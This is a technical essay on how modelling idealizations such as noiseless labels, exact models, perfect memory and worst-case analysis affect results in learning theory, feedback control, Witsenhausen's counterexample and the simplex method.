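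A learner can estimate these probabilities from noisy data. Suppose the true label matches the first test result 70% of the time, and noise flips 10% of labels at random. The observed match rate is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%. A learner who knows the error rate can reverse this calculation: (0.66 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.7. Dividing by 0.8 magnifies the sampling error, so the learner needs about 1.6 times as much data. Any efficient method that uses only statistical queries therefore remains efficient under random noise, so assuming clean labels hides little difficulty for these methods.

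Gaussian elimination isn't a statistical-query method, because it relies on each individual label being right. No efficient statistical-query method can learn parities. If all inputs are equally likely, every wrong parity function matches the true labels exactly half the time, even if its set of bits differs from the secret set by only one, so testing a wrong candidate doesn't reveal how close it is. Blum and colleagues cite a theorem that implies that learning 1,000-bit parities would take at least about 2^332 queries, or a tolerance finer than one part in 2^332.

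A class that can be learned efficiently from statistical queries can also be learned efficiently under random noise, but the converse is false. Blum and colleagues' method efficiently learns parities from noisy examples when the secret set lies within roughly the first log n log log n bits, although no efficient statistical query algorithm can.

### Halfspaces and the kind of noise

The correction from 66% to 70% works because every label is equally likely to be wrong. In practice, people mislabel blurred images more often than sharp ones. The Massart noise model allows for this by giving each input its own error rate, up to a limit η < 1/2. An adversary chooses the rates, and the learner doesn't know them. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) places this model between random noise with a fixed rate and the agnostic case, where an adversary can flip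 any small fraction of the labels.

For halfspaces, the kind of noise determines what an efficient learner can achieve when the inputs may follow any distribution:

| Noise | What efficient methods achieve |
|---|---|
| None | Error at most ε |
| Random, same rate η for every input | Within ε of the best halfspace |
| Massart, rates up to η | Error at most η + ε |
| Adversarial | Finding a nearly best halfspace is NP-hard |

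Massart noise never flips a label more often than random noise at rate η does, and often flips it less. It is still harder to handle, because the learner no longer knows how much each average has shrunk. As late as the 2010s, no known efficient method could guarantee even 49% error when η was 1%, according to *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020). *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) then gave the first one, with the guarantee in the table.

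That guarantee can still be weak. If the error rate is 30% for one input in a hundred and zero for the rest, the best halfspace is wrong only 0.3% of the time, but the guarantee allows an error of 30%. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness* proves that no efficient statistical-query method can guarantee an error below a constant fraction of η, even if the best halfspace is almost never wrong. The amount of data needed for Massart noise is well understood, so the difficulty is again computational.

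Assuming a simple input distribution can make learning halfspaces from noisy labels easier. If the inputs are uniform on a sphere, efficient methods get within ε of the best halfspace's error despite Massart noise. If the inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits and ε is fixed, efficient learning is possible even with adversarial noise. For these inputs, *Efficient Proper Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces* (Neeman, 2026) gives a method that takes poly(n) + 2^poly(1/ε) steps if the learner may choose which inputs to see labels for. With only random examples, the best known running time is n^poly(1/ε), so the exponent of n grows as ε shrinks.

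Parities remain hard to learn from noisy examples even when the inputs are uniform, but the kind of noise matters much less there. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) notes that known methods convert adversarial noise into random noise, after which the algorithm of Blum and colleagues applies. Random noise is therefore a roughly acceptable stand-in for real noise when learning parities on uniform inputs, but not when learning halfspaces on arbitrary inputs.

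### Nearly linear rewards

A learner can go wrong because noise corrupts its data or because its model is misspecified, meaning that the model can't represent the true relationship. In a bandit problem, for example, an agent tries actions to find one with a high reward. Each action has d numerical features, and the agent assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. If this is exactly true and there is no noise, d well-chosen trials reveal every weight, and therefore every reward.

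Suppose that the best weighted sum is off by up to ε for each action. Tor Lattimore, Csaba Szepesvári and Gellért Weisz proved in 2020 that an agent can still find an action whose reward is within about ε√d of the best, however many actions there are. The agent estimates an untried action's reward as a combination of the rewards it has seen, so the estimate combines the model's errors with the same coefficients. A 1960 theorem by Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz shows that the agent can choose its trials so that the absolute values of these coefficients never add up to more than √d. Each estimate is then wrong by at most ε(1 + √d), so the action with the highest estimate has a reward at most 2ε(1 + √d) below the best. With d = 100 features and ε = 0.01, that difference is at most 0.22.

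The factor of √d is mostly unavoidable. Suppose one action among a million gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. In 11,000 dimensions, a million feature vectors of length 1 can all be nearly perpendicular to each other, with overlaps between -0.1 and 0.1. If the weights equal the winning action's features, the model predicts 1 for that action and between -0.1 and 0.1 for every other, so it is accurate to within 0.1 for all of them. But the agent can't set these weights without knowing which action wins. It learns almost nothing about the other actions from a failed trial, so it needs about half a million trials on average, compared with at most 11,000 if the linear model were exact.

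This construction comes from *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019), which used it for agents that make a sequence of choices. Twenty choices between two options lead to about a million possible outcomes, and each further choice doubles that number. The paper proves that an agent with a good but imperfect model can need exponentially more data than one with a perfect model, unless the model's accuracy passes certain thresholds. *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (2019) replies that the features in this example are uninformative, and that an agent can find the best action efficiently if the linear model is accurate enough.

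Together, the two results imply that an accuracy of ε is useful if ε√d is small compared with the differences in reward that matter, and may be useless otherwise. Lattimore and colleagues proved an error bound of order ε√d/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, for an agent that makes a sequence of choices and has a simulator and features that describe every policy's value to within ε. With γ = 0.9, the discount term multiplies the bound by 100. A designer who tests only whether a model is "accurate to within 1%" therefore can't tell whether the linear idealization is safe.

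### Bayesian learning with a wrong model

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and multiplies it by the probability of the data under that hypothesis. In simple cases, the learner settles on the best hypothesis even if all of them are wrong. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the learner's only hypotheses are 50% and 90%, with equal starting probabilities. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the odds favour 50% by more than four trillion to one.

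Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, showed that Bayesian inference can fail in ordinary regression, where the learner fits a curve to data points, when its model of the noise is wrong. Their learner assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere, but in the simulated data a fair coin decided whether each point was noisy or lay exactly at the origin. The learner could choose among polynomials up to degree 50, and the best of these was a very simple curve. With 100 data points, the learner still put much of its probability on complicated curves that fitted the noise. In their simulations, it shifted its probability to ever more complicated models as the data grew.

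The exact points caused the poor predictions. When the learner saw only the noisy points, it did well, because its assumption of equal noise was then true. No single curve in the model can represent noise that is zero at the origin and large elsewhere, but a blend of many complicated curves can, if they all pass near the origin and spread out away from it. Such a blend gives the data a high probability, so it gets a high weight under Bayes' rule, although its average predicts the next value poorly. Assuming equal noise therefore hurt the predictions, even though it seems safe because it underestimates the accuracy of half of the points.

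SafeBayes raises the probability of the data to a power between 0 and 1, called the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule. At a rate of 0.4, evidence that would favour one hypothesis by 100 to 1 favours it by only about 6 to 1. This slower updating gives the prior's preference for simple curves more influence. SafeBayes chooses the rate by testing how well individual hypotheses, drawn from the learner's current beliefs, predict each new data point. A blend of hypotheses that predicts well only as a whole does badly on this test. In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and avoided the overfitting. When the model is right, a rate this low wastes information, because 100 data points count as only 40.

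## Model error and hidden state in feedback control

A controller with a wrong model makes wrong predictions, as a learner would, and then acts on them. Those actions change what it measures next, so an error can shrink or grow with each round.

Feedback control means measuring a system's output, comparing it with a target and acting on the difference. Suppose a shower is 5 degrees too cold, and the bather turns the tap far enough to add what they expect will be 5 degrees. If the tap has twice the effect they expect, the water becomes 5 degrees too hot. The next correction makes it 5 degrees too cold again, and the swings never end. In general, if the tap has m times the expected effect, each correction multiplies the error by 1 − m, so the error dies out if m is between 0 and 2 and grows if m is above 2.

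The loop gain is the factor by which a deviation grows or shrinks as it passes once from the measurement through the controller and the system and back to the measurement. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop gain can change before control fails. For the bather, the gain margin is 2.

Delay can also make control fail. Engineers measure it in degrees of phase, with 360° for one full cycle of an oscillation. If a correction arrives 180° late, the error has already changed sign, so the correction adds to the error instead of reducing it. The phase margin is the extra lag that a loop can take before control fails. Gain and phase margins are both stability margins, which describe how far a system can depart from its model before control fails.

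### A regulator that measures everything

The state of a system is a list of numbers, such as positions and velocities, that determines its future once the inputs are known. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the best possible controller under the assumptions that the system obeys known linear equations, that the controller measures the whole state exactly, and that the penalty is quadratic, so a deviation twice as large is penalized four times as much.

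In the simplest case, the state is a single number x that changes at the rate ax + u, where u is the control. The cost is the total of qx² + u² over time. The best rule is u = −kx, with

k = a + √(a² + q).

Suppose the control is actually m times as strong as the model assumes. The state then changes at the rate (a − mk)x, so it shrinks towards zero if m is above a/k. If the system is unstable without control, a is positive. The square root is then larger than a, so k is more than 2a, and a/k is less than 1/2. The regulator therefore works even if the control is only half as strong as expected, or any amount stronger. It has this robustness even though the cost function does not include model error.

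In 1977, Michael Safonov and Michael Athans extended guarantees of this kind to systems with several inputs. The MIT lecture *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) gives the conditions for a single input. The cost must put a positive weight on every deviation of the state and on the control, with no terms that multiply the two together. The system then stays stable if the loop gain is multiplied by any complex number whose real part is at least 1/2. The number is complex because an error can change both the size and the phase of a signal. If it is real, the gain can fall by up to half or rise by any amount. A pure lag of φ degrees corresponds to a number with real part cos φ, which is at least 1/2 for lags up to 60°.

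These two margins hold for every system that meets the conditions, but they cover only errors in the strength and phase of the control input. They also don't guarantee that the system can tolerate a fixed delay. If a is zero, the regulator tolerates a delay of π/(2√q) seconds, which is about 1.6 seconds for q = 1 but 1.6 milliseconds for q = 1,000,000. A designer who asks for very fast control still has the promised 60° of phase margin, but at high frequencies a very short delay is enough to use it up.

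### Estimating the hidden state

Real controllers rarely measure the whole state. In the MIT course, the magnetic levitation experiment measures two of three state variables, and the propeller arm experiment measures only the angle. All the measurements are noisy.

The standard remedy is a Kalman filter, which runs a copy of the model alongside the real system. The filter feeds the same control inputs to the copy, compares the predicted output with the measured one, and corrects the copy's state in proportion to the difference. If the noise is Gaussian (following a bell curve) and the model is exact, the controller with the lowest expected cost applies the LQR rule to the filter's estimate as if it were the true state. This combination is called the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller.

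Engineers who knew about the margins of LQR naturally wondered what margins LQG had. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, answered in an abstract of three words: "There are none." His example has two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w.

The controller measures only x₁, with noise of intensity 1. The disturbance w has intensity σ, and the cost is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The best control is −f times the sum of the two estimates, and the filter corrects each estimate at a rate of d times the prediction error, where

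f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

If the control is really m times as strong as the model assumes, stability requires both

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

and

1 + (1 − m)df > 0.

With q = σ = 60, both f and d are 10. The first condition becomes 16 + 200(m − 1) > 0, so m must be above 0.92. The second becomes 1 + 100(1 − m) > 0, so m must be below 1.01. A control input just over 1% too strong therefore makes the system unstable. If it is 2% too strong, a small deviation eventually doubles about every 16 units of time. These two conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the full stability test raises the lower limit to about 0.93.

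If the controller could measure both state variables, minimizing the same cost function would give a regulator that works for any m above 0.2. Hiding one variable and adding noise shrank the tolerance for extra gain from unlimited to 1%.

The tolerated increase is 1/(df). It depends on the system and has no uniform positive lower bound, because a designer can make it as small as they like by choosing large values of q and σ. If both are a million, it is about one part in a million. Even if both are close to zero, df is about 16 and the limit is only about 6.25%.

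### Why optimality gave no robustness

If the model is exact, each control action moves the real system and the filter's estimate of it by the same amount, so it does not change the estimation error. The designer can therefore choose the best filter and the best control rule separately, and combining them gives the best controller.

If m isn't 1, each action moves the real system and the copy by different amounts, which adds to the estimation error. The control rule then acts on the worse estimate and adds more error. The model doesn't include this loop, so minimizing the model's cost doesn't limit the loop's gain. In Doyle's example, a larger f makes the control respond more strongly to a bad estimate, and a larger d makes the filter respond more strongly to a measurement that differs from its prediction. Both are optimal for the stated costs and noise, and together they amplify the modelling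 error by the product fd.

Designers at the time often lowered the penalty on control, or assumed more noise in the system, hoping to make a controller more robust. Doyle noted that both changes make the margins worse in his example. He suggested instead giving up some of the filter's optimality by adding a suitable kind of fictitious noise.

The effect of the fictitious noise on stability depends on where it enters. Suppose the designer keeps q = 60 but pretends that the disturbance affects only x₂, the variable on which the control acts directly, with an intensity of 10¹². Repeating the stability calculation for this filter gives a tolerated range of m from about 0.2 to 71, which is close to what full measurement allows. However, the filter reacts violently to each measurement and passes much more of the measurement noise on to the control. Assuming extra noise is therefore conservative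 for stability if the noise enters through x₂ alone, but not if it enters through both variables equally, even though the assumption sounds cautious in both cases.

### Adaptive control and the unmodelled motor

Another response to an uncertain model is adaptive control, in which the controller adjusts its own gains while it runs so that the system behaves like a reference model the designer has chosen. Nguyen writes in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited* that unstable adaptive control contributed to the crash of one of NASA's X-15 hypersonic aircraft in the 1960s. At the end of the 1970s, several groups of theorists proved that adaptive controllers could stabilize a linear system with unknown coefficients from any starting point.

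These proofs assumed that the designer knew the system's relative degree, which is roughly the number of integrations between the input and the output. A force on a cart affects its velocity after one integration and its position after two. At high frequencies, each integration adds 90° of lag, so a relative degree of one limits the lag there to 90°. Knowing the relative degree therefore means knowing something about how the system behaves at very high frequencies.

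Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, objected that models are least accurate at exactly those frequencies. Every physical system has some fast dynamics that the designer leaves out, such as the response time of a motor or the flexing of a beam. Their test system had the transfer function

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

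The first factor describes a system that settles at twice its input, with a time constant of one second. The second describes an additional response about 15 times faster, which barely affects slow signals. The designer knows only the first factor and so believes the relative degree is one, when it is three.

The controller sets u = k_y y + k_r r, where y is the measured output and r is the command. Without the fast factor, the gains k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5 would match the reference model perfectly. With the fast factor included, a fixed controller with these gains is still stable, and remains so until k_y reaches about −17. An engineer who fixed the gains would therefore have a gain margin of about 17 and no reason to worry about the missing factor.

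The adaptive version started from k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14, which are also safe values. Rohrs and colleagues simulated it with different commands and with disturbances added to the output:

| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Gains grow steadily, then instability |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability observed |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Instability |
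| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seems to settle, k_y drifts, then instability |
| 0 | 3.0 | Output settles for a long time, then instability |

The lag of the full system reaches 180° at 16.1 radians per second, and the missing factor contributes about half of it. At that frequency, the adjustments reinforce the oscillation they are supposed to remove.

In the last row of the table, the system fails more slowly. With a command of zero, the reference output is also zero, so the tracking error is just the measured output y. The adjustment rule then changes k_y at the rate −y². A constant disturbance keeps y from reaching zero, so k_y keeps falling until it passes −17. For a disturbance of 3, integrating the rate gives a time of roughly 800 seconds. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability varies inversely with the square of the remaining disturbance, so with a disturbance a tenth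 as large, instability would take about a hundred times as long to appear, and an hour-long test could easily miss it.

They concluded that engineers couldn't use the existing adaptive algorithms with confidence. The control theorist Brian Anderson replied in 2005 that knowing the relative degree was sufficient for stability but not necessary, so violating this condition removes the proof of stability but doesn't necessarily make the controller unstable. He attributed the failures to commands that gave the controller too little information and to inputs in the frequency band that the model didn't cover.

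The first of these explanations is easy to check in the example. With a constant command, the output matches the target whenever k_r = 0.5 − k_y. The good gains of −1 and 1.5 satisfy this equation, but so do −17 and 17.5, which put the system on the edge of instability. Because both pairs match the target, nothing stops the gains from drifting along the line between them. A slowly varying command would reveal the difference, because matching the target would also require the right response timing.

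I think Anderson is right about what the simulations refute, because the run at 8 radians per second stayed stable although it violated the same assumption as the run at 16.1. But his explanation helps a designer only with the commands. As Rohrs and colleagues pointed out, the designer can't control disturbances, and the original theorems had left those out too. Assuming that the relative degree was known hid little difficulty if the inputs were slow and informative and the disturbances small, but it hid a lot if the designer wanted the guarantee for all inputs that the theorems had seemed to provide.

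Later designs limit the gains, stop adjusting them when the error is small, or add a term that pulls them back towards zero. Nguyen shows that such changes can stabilize the test system, but it then loses the exact tracking that the original theorems guarantee. In Nguyen's version, a setting that gives a phase margin of 45° leaves the output about 10% short of a constant command, at least when adaptation is very fast.

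### Two controllers without a shared memory

The LQG controller can't measure the whole state, but it stores every measurement it has made. This memory is another idealization, and the theorem that the best controller is linear depends on it. *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Witsenhausen, 1968) drops the assumption of memory in about the smallest problem possible.

A random number x₀ has mean zero and standard deviation σ. A first controller observes x₀ exactly and adds u₁ to it, with a penalty of k²u₁², to get x₁. A second controller sees only x₁ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and chooses u₂, whose size is not penalized. The final penalty is (x₁ − u₂)², so the second controller has to guess x₁. The standard benchmark has k = 0.2 and σ = 5.

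With perfect memory the problem is trivial. The first controller does nothing, the second sets u₂ equal to the remembered x₀, and the cost is zero. Without memory, the first controller could cancel x₀ completely, at an average cost of k²σ² = 1, so that x₁ is always zero and the second has nothing to correct. The best pair of linear rules achieves a cost of 0.96, mostly by barely changing x₀ and having the second controller estimate x₁ from its noisy observation.

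Witsenhausen found a nonlinear pair of controllers with less than half the cost. The first controller sends a message to the second through the state, which it moves to +5 if x₀ is positive and to −5 if x₀ is negative. The second then only has to distinguish +5 from −5, and noise of size 1 almost never causes an error. Nearly all of the cost of 0.404 comes from moving the state.

With more levels, the first controller can send its message with less control effort. For example, it could round x₀ to the nearest multiple of 7. The average squared rounding error is 7²/12, or about 4.1, which adds 0.163 to the objective. The second controller picks the wrong multiple only if the noise exceeds 3.5 in magnitude, and these errors add about 0.023.

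| Design, with k = 0.2 and σ = 5 | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| First controller cancels x₀ | 1 |
| Best linear pair | 0.96 |
| Two levels, +5 and −5 | 0.404 |
| Rounding to multiples of 7 | About 0.19 |
| Best known in 2012 | 0.1669 |
| Perfect memory | 0 |

The 2012 figure comes from *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, by Kron, Gattami and colleagues. Four years earlier, a review by Ho had reported a belief that the best design of 2001 could not be improved further. The review also explains why the linear pair looked so convincing. If one controller uses its linear rule, the other's best reply is linear too, so the pair is an equilibrium. The large improvement requires changing both rules together, even though the two controllers have the same objective.

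By the monotonicity argument, losing memory could only raise the lowest achievable cost. It also changed the best policy from a simple formula to something nobody can write down. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, determined exactly when linear rules are optimal. If σ is at most 1/2, they are optimal for every k. For larger σ, they are optimal only if k is at or above a threshold, which is about 1.57 for σ = 1 and 1.98 for σ = 5, and approaches 2 as σ grows. The benchmark's k of 0.2 is far below the threshold, so linear control fails for more than a few odd parameter values.

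Below the threshold, Lu and Li also prove that the ratio of x₁ to x₀ under an optimal rule does not approach a limit as x₀ tends to plus or minus infinity. An optimal rule therefore has no exact formula built from a finite number of algebraic operations, exponentials and logarithms, though rules with such formulas may still come very close to the optimal cost.

The assumption of perfect memory fails in many practical settings. Witsenhausen lists controllers with limited memory and large systems such as air traffic control, where separate stations act on different information. Communication is another example, since the sender and receiver never have the same data.

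### The same problem with a worst-case criterion

Linear control becomes optimal again if the designer measures performance differently. Rotkowitz (2006), in *Linear Controllers are Uniformly Optimal for the Witsenhausen Counterexample*, kept both controllers and their separate information but replaced the expected cost with a worst-case ratio. Write x₀ as σw, so that w and the measurement noise v are on the same scale. The criterion is then the largest possible value of

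(k²u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)²)/(w² + v²)

over every w and v that aren't both zero.

The two-level design does very badly by this standard. If x₀ is barely above zero and there is no measurement noise, the first controller still moves the state to 5, at a cost of 1. The ratio has no upper limit because the disturbance can be arbitrarily close to zero. The best linear pair keeps the ratio to about 0.82 for the benchmark.

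A short proof shows that no nonlinear pair does better. Each controller must do nothing when it observes zero, or tiny disturbances would make the ratio unbounded. For any pair of rules, let a be the first controller's action when x₀ is 1. If the measurement noise is −(1 + a), the second controller observes zero and does nothing. The ratio then equals the worst ratio of a linear pair whose first rule is u₁ = ax₀ and whose second rule is the best linear response. Every nonlinear pair is therefore at least as bad as some linear pair.

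Assuming perfect memory thus hid a serious difficulty under the average-cost criterion, but did not affect whether linear rules are optimal under the worst-case criterion. This doesn't make the worst-case criterion a better choice. If the noise is Gaussian and the designer cares about average cost, most of the linear pair's cost is avoidable.

### Treating an estimated model as true

The simplest way to control an unknown system is to estimate a model from data and then design the best controller for that model, as if it were correct. Engineers call this certainty equivalence. It often loses very little performance, though it may sound reckless after Doyle's example.

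The one-variable regulator shows why. Let a = 1 and q = 3, and add random disturbances of intensity 1, so that the aim is to minimize the average cost per unit of time. The best gain is k = 3, and the average cost with any other gain above 1 exceeds the minimum by

(k − 3)²/(2(k − 1)).

If the engineer estimates a as 1.1, the formula for the best gain gives 3.15. The cost rises from 3 to about 3.005, so a 10% model error raises the cost by less than 0.2%. A 1% error raises it by about 0.002%. The cost curve is flat near the best gain, so a small error in the gain has only a second-order effect. The general bound of 2Kε for optimizing in a wrong model also holds here, but it is much too pessimistic for small errors.

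Large errors, however, can leave the system unstable. If the engineer estimates a as −1, the formula gives k = 1, which is too weak, and the average cost is infinite.

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that the squared-error behaviour holds in general. If the error in the estimated model is at most ε, and ε is small enough, the control cost under certainty equivalence is at most Cε² above that of the best controller. The result covers both controllers that measure the whole state and LQG controllers, which must estimate it.

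The LQG result is compatible with Doyle's, even though Doyle's controller is exactly the one that certainty equivalence prescribes. Mania and colleagues discuss this apparent contradiction. A guaranteed margin would have to hold for every system, whereas in their theorem both C and how small the error must be depend on the system. With q = σ = 60 in Doyle's example, a 1% error in the gain is already too large for the squared-error bound, but the bound can hold if the error is far smaller.

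No constants could work for all systems. Mania and colleagues give the example of a state that changes at each step by ε times the control. If the estimate of this effect is off by ε, the model may contain no effect, and nobody can design a controller from it.

Their explicit limit on the error for LQG is also very strict. It includes a factor that shrinks with the eleventh power of Γ, which is 1 plus the size of the largest matrix in the problem. If Γ is 10, this factor is one part in 100 billion. The limit is a sufficient condition, and real systems may tolerate far larger errors, since robustness tests are often over-cautious.

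An engineer who isn't sure that the error is small can design for a range of models instead. Mania and colleagues compare certainty equivalence with a robust controller of this type, from earlier work by Sarah Dean and colleagues, for systems whose whole state is measurable. The bound on the extra cost is proportional to ε for the robust controller and ε² for certainty equivalence, but the robust controller is guaranteed to stabilize the system for much larger values of ε. Since the error in an estimated model typically falls as 1/√N with N data points, this bound falls as 1/√N for the robust controller and as 1/N for certainty equivalence.

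The same difference appears when a controller learns while operating. Over T steps, its regret (the total performance lost relative to the optimal controller) grows roughly as T^(2/3) with the robust method and as √T with certainty equivalence. For a million steps, that is 10,000 compared with 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Caution is therefore worthwhile only until the data have made the model accurate enough. The timing depends on the system, so Doyle's advice to check the margins of each design still applies.

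## When the worst case is too pessimistic

A robust controller is designed for the worst model in a range. By the monotonicity argument, assuming the worst case is conservative for guarantees but not for impossibility results. Even if every method fails on some problem in a large set, one method may still succeed on all the problems people actually have.

### The simplex method

A linear program is the problem of maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints, such as finding the most profitable mix of products that a factory can make from limited materials. The allowed solutions form a polyhedron, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and one of its corners is normally a best solution. The simplex method starts at a corner and moves along edges to better corners until no neighbouring corner is better. When several edges lead to better corners, a pivot rule determines which one to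 follow.

In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty constructed a slightly squashed cube on which the method can take exponentially many steps. In three dimensions, the task is to maximize x₃ under constraints such as

0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1

x₁/4 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 − x₁/4

x₂/4 ≤ x₃ ≤ 1 − x₂/4.

A single edge leads from the corner (0, 0, 0) to the best corner, (0, 0, 1). But another path visits all eight corners, and x₃ rises at every step: 0, 1/16, 3/16, 1/4, 3/4, 13/16, 15/16, 1. In d dimensions, the long path has 2^d − 1 steps. With 50 variables, a computer taking a million steps a second would need about 36 years to follow it.

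Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, report that for almost every major pivot rule, theorists have found examples on which the simplex method takes exponentially many steps. In practice, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem, and the method remains one of the most popular for linear programs. The exponential examples also apply only to the simplex method, and other algorithms have long been able to solve every linear program in polynomial time.

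In *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, Spielman and Teng (2001) proposed a measure between the worst case and the average case. An adversary chooses any linear program, scaled so that its numbers are at most about 1. Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is then added to the numbers in the constraints. The smoothed complexity is the largest expected number of steps the adversary can force. They proved that it is polynomial in the number of variables d, the number of constraints n, and 1/σ.

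Their polynomial was enormous, of order n⁸⁶d⁵⁵/σ³⁰. With 10 variables, 20 constraints and σ = 0.01, that is about 10²²⁷, although such a problem has at most 184,756 corners. The result therefore explained why the growth isn't exponential without predicting the running time of any real problem. Bach and Huiberts reduced the main term to

d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4) / √σ,

which is about 38,000 in the same example, ignoring constants. They also constructed problems on which every simplex method needs at least about √(d/σ) steps, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the dependence on σ is close to the best possible. Those problems are unrealistic too, since the construction uses (4/σ)^d constraints, or about 10²⁶ for these values.

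### How noise shortens the path

These proofs use the shadow vertex rule. It starts from an objective whose best corner is known and gradually changes it into the real objective, moving to a new corner whenever the best one changes. The polyhedron's shadow on the plane containing both objectives is a polygon, and the path follows its outline, so the number of steps is at most the number of corners of the polygon.

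Noise makes it likely that most corners on the path stick out beyond their neighbours by at least an amount h proportional to σ. A corner can stick out that far only if one of its edges is long or the outline turns sharply there. The perimeter limits the number of long edges, and there can be only so many sharp turns because all the turns add up to 360°.

A regular polygon shows how many corners this allows. If it has N corners and a radius of 1, each edge has length about 2π/N and each turn is about 2π/N radians, so a corner sticks out by about (2π/N)². N is therefore at most about 2π/√h, which is about 6,300 for h = 10⁻⁶. A polygon with 2⁵⁰ corners would need an h of about 3 × 10⁻²⁹, and even slight noise would destroy such a fine structure.

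### Whether real problems contain the noise

Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* that this model describes real linear programs poorly. Typically, more than 99.9% of the numbers in a real program's constraints are zero, but Gaussian noise would leave none at zero. If the noise changes only the non-zero numbers, Bland's rule, a standard pivot rule, still takes exponentially many steps on the Klee–Minty cube. The construction works for any squashing factors below 1/2, even unequal ones, so small changes to the factors of 1/4 make no difference.

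The numbers in real constraints may also depend on each other. In one well-known test problem, randomly changing the non-round coefficients in one constraint by 0.1% makes the original solution violate that constraint by an average of 150%, so their exact values presumably matter.

Bach and colleagues therefore looked for noise in the software and found that every major modern solver deliberately perturbs the problem by about as much as the error it tolerates, typically 10⁻⁶. They proved that a simplex method with such perturbations takes an expected polynomial number of steps on suitably scaled problems. This analysis keeps the zeros in the problem and doesn't assume that the data are noisy.

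In November 2026 OpenAI disproved the conjecture that a path of polynomial length always connects any two corners of a polyhedron, as Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*. No pivot rule can therefore make a simplex method that visits only exact corners, as the textbook method does, polynomial in the worst case. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, expects little practical effect. The smallest polyhedron in the construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, and real solvers don't keep to exact corners. She concludes that perturbing the bounds provably speeds up the simplex method.

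On the same day, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning that its number of arithmetic operations doesn't depend on how many digits the data have. The outlook for the problem thus improved while the outlook for one method worsened.

Like noise, a problem's structure can remove bad cases. If every corner has only 0s and 1s as coordinates, as in many yes/no planning problems, a polynomial number of simplex steps is enough however many constraints there are, according to *Polynomial sequences of Simplex pivots on 0/1-polytopes* (2026).

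### Learning thresholds from an adversary

The temperature thresholds that were easy to learn from random patients become impossible to learn if an adversary chooses the patients one at a time. The adversary presents a temperature in the middle of an interval, tosses a coin for the label, and continues in whichever half still contains a threshold that fits every label so far. The learner is wrong half the time, so it makes about 5,000 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, while the best threshold in hindsight makes none. The difference between the two, called regret, therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

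The Littlestone dimension, L, is the largest number of rounds for which an adversary can keep this up, with both labels possible in every round and some rule always fitting the answers. In the worst case, the best achievable regret over T rounds is about √(LT). Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because the adversary can halve an interval forever. If the thermometer shows only tenths of a degree from 35 to 42, L is only 6, so the problem was impossible partly because we assumed infinitely precise measurement.

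Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari introduced a smoothed version of this game in *Online Learning* (2011). In the form that Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, study, the adversary chooses a probability distribution in each round instead of an exact example. The density may be at most 1/σ times the uniform density, so with σ = 0.01 the adversary must spread its choice over at least 1% of the range. For rules of VC dimension d, the regret is then at most about

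√(Td ln(T/(dσ))) + d ln(T/(dσ)).

For thresholds with T = 10,000 and σ = 0.01, this is about 390, ignoring constants and further logarithms. For σ = 10⁻⁶ it is about 500, so letting the adversary aim 10,000 times more precisely raises it by less than a third.

For thresholds, the learner can use a grid with spacing σ/T. The best threshold disagrees with the nearest grid point only on temperatures between the two. If that gap were fixed in advance, the adversary's temperature would land in it with probability at most 1/T in each round, or at most about once on average in the whole game. The learner can follow a weighted vote of the T/σ grid thresholds, which has regret of about √(T ln(T/σ)).

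But the best threshold depends on the data, and an adaptive adversary can react to all earlier rounds. Haghtalab and colleagues handle this by comparing the adversary's choices with independent uniform ones. If we draw many uniform temperatures in each round and accept each with probability σ times the adversary's density there, the first accepted temperature has exactly the distribution the adversary chose. With σ = 0.01, about 1,400 draws per round give a 99% chance that all 10,000 rounds have an accepted temperature. The adversary's examples are then a subset of 14 million uniform ones, which rarely cluster in any tiny gap.

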